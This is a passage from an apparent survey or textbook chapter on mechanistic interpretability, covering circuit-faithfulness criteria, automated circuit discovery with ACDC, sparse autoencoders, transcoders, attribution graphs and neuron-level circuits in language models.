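should be small. The circuit with only A fails, because removing A leaves the circuit at 0.5 and the model at 4.0. The circuit with both heads passes, because it falls when the model falls.

The third criterion, minimality, excludes nodes that do nothing. For each node *v* in the circuit, there must be some set *K* of other nodes such that removing *v* as well makes a large difference:

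|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

In the circuit with both heads, removing B alone changes nothing, but removing it after A lowers performance by 3.5. B therefore belongs in the circuit, unlike a node whose removal makes no difference regardless of which other nodes are missing.

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers, among others. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it would have been the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But when the team ablated whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was missing components.

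The larger circuit passed that test, and in the minimality test each of its nodes accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference. It failed a harder completeness test, in which the team added nodes to *K* one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatch reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets that produced these large mismatches usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team did not explain them.

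### Automating the search

Tracing this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC compares the predictions of the remaining subgraph with those of the full model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

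1. Choose a graph, a set of prompts with corrupted versions, and a threshold.
2. Start with every edge in place, and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
4. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

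Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.020. Removing one edge raises the divergence by 0.004, to 0.024, so the edge is removed. Removing the next would raise it by 0.026, to 0.050, so that edge is kept. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so small losses can accumulate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a threshold of about 0.0006 left a circuit in Pythia-1.4B with a divergence of 0.50.

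ACDC did well on a task where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the Mary-and-John task, every head in Conmy and colleagues' example circuit was also in Wang and colleagues' circuit. But ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers. It never recovered them when it optimised the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

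The results also depended heavily on the replacement values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when the replacement values were zeros, but it did poorly when they came from corrupted prompts. For the language models, they could only compare ACDC's circuits with those found by other researchers, which they warn probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

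A pruned circuit isn't necessarily the smallest one that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a network that should output its second input, *x*₂. Three of its components output *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. The network combines its components' outputs with XOR, so the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves a single component that gives the right answer. An algorithm that tests one removal at a time would stop at three components.

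An algorithm has to keep going back over the edges until it can't remove any more, even if it only needs to guarantee that no single remaining edge is dispensable. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of tests can then grow with the square of the graph's size. GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges, and the square of that is about a billion. ACDC makes one pass, so its circuits may contain edges that became unnecessary only when it later removed others.

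### A different standard for a circuit

In the work on InceptionV1, researchers knew what the neurons responded to before they interpreted the weights between them. In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, a subgraph counts as a circuit if it preserves a behaviour on a chosen dataset, and researchers work out what its nodes do afterwards. Wang and colleagues interpreted the heads as they went along, but their definition of a circuit already required only a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". Khadka automates the search by training a single program to prune graphs for many behaviours, but does not interpret the resulting circuits.

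The new standard is useful because a computer can apply it and because it doesn't limit the nodes to things people have words for. But a faithful subgraph with a thousand unlabelled edges doesn't explain how the model solves the task. Wang and colleagues would have measured the same 87% without knowing what an S-inhibition head does, but they based their prediction about the extra "Mary" on the heads' roles.

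Under this standard, a circuit also depends on the inputs and procedure used to find it. Hadad and colleagues found that in image models, tiny changes to the input could destroy the faithfulness of circuits that researchers had selected on sampled inputs. The procedure also affected Khadka's results. On a task about logical statements, the trained program first found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After a little more training on that task, it found a circuit of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92.

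Researchers also have to choose what counts as a node. In the experiments described so far, a node is an activation that researchers can replace. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a node as a set of weights. Each head is one node, made up of its value and output matrices, and each MLP layer is two nodes, one for each of its matrices. GPT-2 small has 168 nodes under this definition.

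The two definitions give different nodes for the Mary-and-John task. A head has a separate activation at every token position but only one set of weights, so a circuit whose nodes are weights can't have a separate node for a head at the second "John". Zhang and colleagues also leave the query and key matrices out of their nodes, so no node includes the query matrices that the name movers use to read the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

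Zhang and colleagues rank nodes by how closely the task's gradients agree across different sentences. These gradients give the effect of small changes to the weights, and the search doesn't need corrupted prompts. They report that the top ten heads for the Mary-and-John task all match the known circuit. To evaluate their rankings, however, they replace activations with values from corrupted prompts, so they still use activations to test a circuit defined by weights.

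### Whether the connections are part of the claim

A circuit diagram has arrows as well as nodes, but many tests of circuits check only the nodes. Suppose that a circuit includes an edge from head A to head C and omits the edge from A to head D, though C and D are both in it. There are two ways to run this circuit:

- **Edge-level evaluation** gives C the output of A on the real prompt and gives D the output of A on the corrupted prompt.
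- **Source-level evaluation** gives both of them the real output, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

If D uses A's output to help produce the answer, the circuit's result on the second test depends partly on an edge that the circuit leaves out. The test is a fair way to check whether a set of components is enough for the task, but it is too lenient for checking whether information flows along the arrows in the diagram. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by ablating nodes, so that figure supports their choice of heads. The evidence for their arrows comes from path patching, which they used to test individual connections but not whether those connections are enough together.

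In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu, Dutta and Gurevych measured how much the two evaluations differ. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words, so they chose a task whose rule is the same whichever words are used. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and must then produce the target, which an induction head can do.

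They divided the words into four bands by how often each occurs in the training data, and added a control set that mixes the bands in their natural proportions. They then ran ACDC on three fresh sets of examples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

#### Different edges, similar performance

In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the band used to find it, but the circuits had few edges in common. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band, so new examples of the same kind of word changed the circuit almost as much as a different kind of word did.

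To find out whether the differences mattered, the team started with the edges that occurred in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the edges found in only one band and measured the improvement on that band and on the others:

| Model | Edges in a circuit | Core's share of the circuit's accuracy | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
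| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 71% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 67% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 53% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 45% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 14% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Edges that looked specific to one band helped the other bands almost as much. A larger core, made up of every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several usable routes, and that which one ACDC finds depends on small differences in the examples.

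One result seems to contradict this. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones. The team's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. This is plausible, and a separate experiment supports the wider conclusion without relying on circuits. The team replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

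#### The gap between the two evaluations

For the universal core, source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B, where the two accuracies were about 97% and about 12%. Measuring accuracy at source level therefore makes an edge set that fails most of the time appear to solve the task almost perfectly. It even appears better than the complete circuits, which averaged 88% at edge level.

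The 85 points apply to the universal core, which omits many edges that the complete circuits contain, so they don't measure how wrong published circuits are. The complete circuits average 88%, so a more lenient test could add at most 12 points. The result does show that source-level evaluation can hardly distinguish a circuit with the right edges from one that lacks most of what it needs. This problem was worst in the largest model tested. Checking the connections in a circuit diagram therefore requires edge-level tests.

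#### Could the method have detected a real difference?

A method that always finds interchangeable circuits would be uninformative, so the team built a task with two mechanisms. The first word of the prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, while ablating the MLP layers after the first impaired only the memorised answers.

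The team ran the same analysis on those six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's examples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are cleanly separated. However, the team trained these four-layer models for this purpose, so the control doesn't show that the method would detect mechanisms that compete or partly overlap in an ordinary language model.

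The team also repeated part of the study on a task where the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject, with another noun in between, and extracted 75 more circuits. Edges specific to one band again worked nearly as well on the others, giving 94 to 99% of the benefit. Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger. In four of the five models, circuits found on common words now transferred better to rarer words than circuits found on rarer words did to common ones, which fits the view that the earlier asymmetry came from circuit size. The team didn't compare source-level and edge-level evaluation on this task, so the evidence for the 85-point gap comes from a single copying task.

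The study is also limited to one family of models, none larger than 1.4 billion parameters, and varies only word frequency. It relies mainly on ACDC, although a second search method also found no consistent advantage for the band used to find a circuit. The main test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the analysis could not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. It also could not show whether a head passes on different information for rare and common words, because both circuits would contain the same head and edges.

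## Learned features as the nodes of a circuit

An attention head or MLP layer writes many kinds of information to the residual stream, and a circuit whose nodes are whole heads or layers can't show which kind a later component uses. Features would make finer nodes with clearer meanings, as they did in InceptionV1. But under superposition, researchers can't find features by looking at neurons one at a time, so they train a second network to find them.

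### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation vector *x* as

*x* = *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, each *f*(*x*) is the activation of the corresponding feature, *b* is a constant vector, and *ε*(*x*) is the error, which is whatever the other terms don't reproduce. Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero.

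Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the constant is zero and *x* is (3, 4.1). The first two directions reproduce *x* exactly, with activations of 3 and 4.1. The third comes close on its own, with an activation of 5 and an error of (0, 0.1). If the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 per unit of activation, it is 0.71 for the exact solution and 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 for the approximate one. Training therefore favours the single feature despite its small error.

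Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. Each layer had one SAE for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. The SAEs' reconstruction errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. The team made each error a node alongside the features, so the decomposition is exact and the model's output doesn't change.

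### A feature circuit for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In the hardest kind, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

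Patching every feature separately would take too many runs, so the team estimated the effects from gradients. If a feature's activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and the logit difference rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes between 2 and 5, so they averaged the slope over ten points in that range. They kept the nodes with large effects, then selected edges in a similar way.

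A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to explain half. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favors features, because an error node contains an entire vector and a neuron is a single number. They found that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged performance. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words that might not occur in the test sentences.

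The team raised the threshold until the circuit for the athlete sentences had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. Together, these nodes form a sensible algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause about the managers and carry the subject's number to that point. But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so this algorithm accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

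A second experiment tested whether people understood the features well enough to act on their labels. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and on balanced data it identified the profession only 61.9% of the time. The team judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant to the profession, and removing them raised accuracy to 88.5%. Removing 55 neurons raised it only to 75.5%, even though the team used the balanced data to help choose them. The improvement from removing features is better evidence for the labels than crowdworkers' ratings of how interpretable the features look, since wrong labels would have led the team to remove the wrong features.

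### Transcoders

An edge between two SAE features often passes through an MLP layer, so its strength depends on other features. Suppose feature A adds its activation to a ReLU neuron's input, and feature B subtracts 3 whenever it is active. Raising A from 0 to 2 raises the neuron's output by 2 if B is inactive but has no effect if B is active, so no single weight describes the connection from A to whatever the neuron feeds.

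A transcoder avoids this by including the nonlinear step in the feature. It takes the vector *x* that an MLP layer reads and predicts the vector *y* that the layer writes:

*a* = JumpReLU(*Ex*)

*ŷ* = *Da*

The encoder matrix *E* has one row per feature, and the decoder matrix *D* has one column per feature. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared length of *ŷ* − *y* plus a sparsity penalty. An SAE reproduces the vector it reads, so it describes what the network represents at one point. A transcoder reproduces a layer's output from the layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation.

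Only the residual stream and the attention layers lie between one transcoder feature's output and a later one's input, and this path is linear if researchers fix the attention patterns and the divisors of layer normalisation. The connection through the stream is the virtual weight, which is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder column and the later feature's encoder row. It does not depend on which other features are active. But both vectors come from the transcoders, so this is a weight in a substitute for the network.

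### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used transcoders to trace how an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku each produced a particular token on a particular prompt. In one example, a model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

#### Training a cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder feature reads at one layer and writes to the same layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also write to the outputs of all later MLP layers, through a separate decoder for each. The prediction for the third layer's MLP output is

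*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

where *a*₁ contains the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and *D*₁₃ is the matrix through which they write to layer 3. An ordinary transcoder has only the last term.

The extra decoders shorten the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. Average path length from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate. In the ordinary transcoders' graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph hides this interaction if it also happens in the real model.

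The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

#### Replacing the MLP layers

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions produces what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors can accumulate. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. Even so, a replacement model whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time isn't accurate enough to explain individual answers.

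#### Correcting it for one prompt

The team therefore builds a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and the divisors used in layer normalisation.
2. Fix both at the saved values in the replacement model.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

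Step 3 guarantees that this model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

The differences added in step 3 appear in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace what produced them. In the graph of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal but not what had activated them.

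#### Calculating the edges

Besides error nodes, the graph has nodes for the active features, the token embeddings and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛₜ is the sum over all linear paths between them. A path may stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads, in which case it includes each head's OV matrix and its fixed attention share. For a token embedding or an error node, the calculation uses its vector directly.

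Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and a late feature at "in" promotes the token "Rome". One head gives "Colosseum" an attention share of 0.8, and the product of the source's decoder, the OV matrix and the target's encoder is 2. With invented activations, the incoming edges might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" feature at "Colosseum" | 4 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 6.4 |
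| "Place name comes next" feature at "in" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error node at "in" | | | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 8.5 |

The edges add up to the target feature's input before JumpReLU. If the target's threshold is 2, its activation is 8.5, and about three quarters of that comes from the "Colosseum" feature.

#### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *M* is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

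*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (1 − *M*)⁻¹ − 1

where 1 is the identity matrix. Suppose the output receives 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y, which become 0.75 and 0.25. If X receives equal amounts from P and Q, and Y receives input only from Q, then P has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and Q has 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. The signs disappear, so a feature that opposes the answer can rank as highly as one that supports it.

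The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The team measures the loss with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for. The results for another acronym prompt were:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
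|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

#### Reading the graph

In the "DAG" graph, paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote words with the right first letter in the right place. These feed features for "DAG" as a whole. The team had to combine nodes by hand to get a diagram this simple. For example, three separate features respond to the word "Digital", and they can be combined because only the word's first letter matters here.

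Grouping is often necessary because transcoders divide concepts more finely than people do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder got larger. A larger transcoder reproduces the model better but may spread one idea over more nodes.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, which can matter when something has switched them off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. They can add these features to the graph by hand if they suspect they are involved, or find them by comparing the prompt with one about an unknown name.

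### Contributions on one prompt and weights for all prompts

The nodes of an attribution graph are features, as Olah and colleagues proposed for circuits in 2020, but a training procedure has chosen them. Unlike the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are the same for every image, an edge in an attribution graph depends on the source's activation and on the attention patterns. If the "Colosseum" feature had an activation of 2 instead of 4, its edge would be 3.2 instead of 6.4. Ameisen and colleagues say that the ideal would be interpretable units with interpretable connections that hold on every input, and that their graphs fall short of this.

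Like the 2020 edges, the virtual weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt. But they include accidental connections, as the virtual weights between neurons do, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. The team also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together on those tokens.

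One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight *V* by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

*V* × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ)

If a source always has an activation of 4 when the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 2. A virtual weight of 5 becomes 0 if the source and target are never active at the same time. This weighting made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable. But the weight from a source that always prevents the target from activating also becomes 0, so the weighting can erase the strongest inhibitory connections. And because it relies so heavily on the activations, some tiny virtual weights end up among the strongest connections.

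Virtual weights are easier to interpret when the inputs are restricted. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For 36 + 59, one pathway uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5, while another estimates that the total is around 92, and together they give 95.

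The first pathway needs an intermediate feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" because a transcoder feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers before it applies a threshold. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers can't detect only sums of 5. Ordinary neurons have the same limitation, so the intermediate step isn't necessarily an artefact of the transcoder.

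### What frozen attention leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns hides why a head attends where it does. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that a head found "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the essential step in induction. Elhage and colleagues could explain that step in their two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues describe its absence here as a kind of regression. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) similarly criticizes feature circuits in general for treating attention as a constant.

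Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore part of the missing explanation by dividing attention scores into pairs of features. Elhage and colleagues had expanded the score according to which layer wrote each part of the stream. If an SAE writes the stream as a sum of features instead, the expansion has one term for every pair:

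*f*ᵢ(*x*) *f*ⱼ(*x*′) *v*ᵢᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Kv*ⱼ

Here, *x* and *x*′ are the streams at the current and earlier positions. There are also terms for the constants and the errors.

When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue". With invented numbers, the main terms might be:

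| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Comes after Mary" at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The score is 5, and either match alone would raise it. So the heads do more than the simple induction head described earlier, which matched only the preceding token.

Researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoder features that are several layers apart, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and can't pass through a chain of heads. The contribution of a single head to an edge is

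*a*ₛ*a*ₜ(*v*ₜᵀ*OVv*ₛ) × attention share

This change puts MLP layers between the features again, so the MLPs' contribution to each edge is no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team had also tried methods that divide up the attention layers' outputs, but these accumulated larger errors, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

The new graphs showed a mechanism that the old ones could not. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The inputs from "banana" looked much the same in both cases, but different heads carried them. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and another group did when it was wrong. When the team replaced "yellow" with "red" in the features these heads used to form their queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

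Some of the explanation is still missing. The pairs explain an attention score but not the resulting share of attention, so researchers still have to look by hand for important competitors at other positions. Error nodes also leave gaps. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to the right option because of features for "correct answer", but error nodes hid much of how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

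### Does an attribution graph explain the computation?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. They make this point about their own graphs, whose nodes are pieces of weight matrices, and mention cross-layer transcoders as a parallel case. A full explanation, in their view, would be an algorithm equivalent to the network's own. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output.

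Suppose a node has inputs *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 and an output of 6. It might compute *xy* or 3*x* + 2*y* − 6. In both cases, multiplying each input by its gradient gives a contribution of 6 from *x* and 6 from *y*, and setting either input to zero gives an output of 0. The functions differ when both inputs change. Doubling both gives 24 for the first function and 18 for the second.

Gradients can also miss an influence. If an attention head scores two positions 10 and 0, it gives the first one 99.995% of its attention. Lowering that score by 1 changes the share by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the gradient is almost zero. Yet removing whatever produced the score of 10 would reduce the share to 50%. Bushnaq and colleagues give saturated attention as an example.

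The objection applies differently to transcoder graphs. In the local replacement model, the function connecting the features is known, since each feature sums its inputs and applies JumpReLU. Researchers could run that model with altered activations if they included the inactive features that the graph leaves out. But the attention patterns, divisors and errors come from a run of the original model, so a new prompt needs a new run. The original model also may not use the same function. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different mechanism from the original model's.

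Their defence is to test the graph's predictions on the original model. They change a group of features and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted. On the acronym prompt, they reversed the sign of the "Digital" features, which weakened the features for a word starting with D. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features for "DA", as expected. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98 but left the estimate of its size mostly intact.

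Some of these predictions were almost certain to succeed, because the tests hold the attention patterns fixed, so a change to one feature reaches the next through the same linear path used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say this direct effect comes almost "for free", and that the real test is whether the effects continue along the chain. They also chose the layers where each change had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to alter the output. The successful cases are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

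Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. The team also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short stretches of an attribution graph therefore have better support than long chains from the prompt to the answer. These tests also stay close to a single prompt, so they can't show that the same connections would explain the model's behaviour on another.

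## Neurons as the nodes of a circuit

Researchers who trace circuits through transcoders accept error nodes and an approximate copy of the MLP layers because they expect the model's neurons to make worse nodes. Some neurons are polysemantic, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Circuits made of neurons have also looked too large. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a behaviour, but fewer than 100 features explained most of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers dismissed neurons too early, because comparisons like this one treated the wrong values as neurons and estimated their effects with a noisy method.

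### Before and after the down-projection

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the neurons, instead of using the activations that the layer's writing matrix (the "down-projection") multiplies to produce that output.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), so the layer's output is (1.2, 1.6). A circuit needs one node to include this neuron's effect if its nodes are activations, but two if they are output coordinates. Keeping only the second coordinate would leave (0, 1.6), which points in a different direction and may affect later layers differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, the output has 4,096 coordinates, so one neuron's effect can spread over thousands of nodes. Arora and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because the activations have a privileged basis and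 the outputs don't.

They tested this on the four kinds of subject–verb agreement sentence that Marks and colleagues had used. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. They measured the difference in logits between the two forms of the verb. The team scored every candidate node by its estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-scoring nodes, and replaced all the others with their average activations. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and several kinds of node.

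Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

### A better estimate of each neuron's effect

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they scored the nodes. They had first used the averaged gradients of Marks and colleagues. They replaced these with RelP (relevance patching), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed at about the same time. RelP takes a single gradient, but from a version of the model with simpler nonlinear steps:

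- It fixes the attention shares and the divisors of layer normalisation at their values from the real run, as attribution graphs do.
- Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. RelP holds that number fixed too.
- Llama's neurons also multiply two weighted sums together, after passing one of them through SiLU. RelP halves the gradient through each side of the product.

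These rules matter because ordinary gradients can be misleading. For an input of −2, SiLU multiplies by about 0.12 and outputs −0.24. The slope there is −0.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives a contribution of +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Holding the 0.12 fixed gives a contribution of −0.24, which matches the output. The halving rule prevents double counting. In the earlier example of a node that multiplies 2 by 3, gradients assign the full 6 to each input, while RelP assigns 3 to each. RelP's contributions add up to the output of 6, but splitting them equally is a convention.

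Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the patching results had a correlation of 0.006 with estimates from a single ordinary gradient and 0.956 with estimates from RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Better scores alone aren't enough, though. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the setup of Marks and colleagues and applied RelP to the same small model, but they still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of its performance. The choice of which numbers to call neurons probably matters more than better scores.

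### A circuit of about 200 neurons

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on the agreement sentences. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, even though the team counted a neuron separately at each token position. Ablating only those 200 removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features and had no error nodes. Arora and colleagues report similar results for two Gemma 2 models.

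However, the circuit leaves out an essential part of the computation. All of its nodes are MLP neurons, but only attention heads can carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The connections are also much less compact than the nodes. To exceed 80% faithfulness, the team started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges, too many to read in a diagram.

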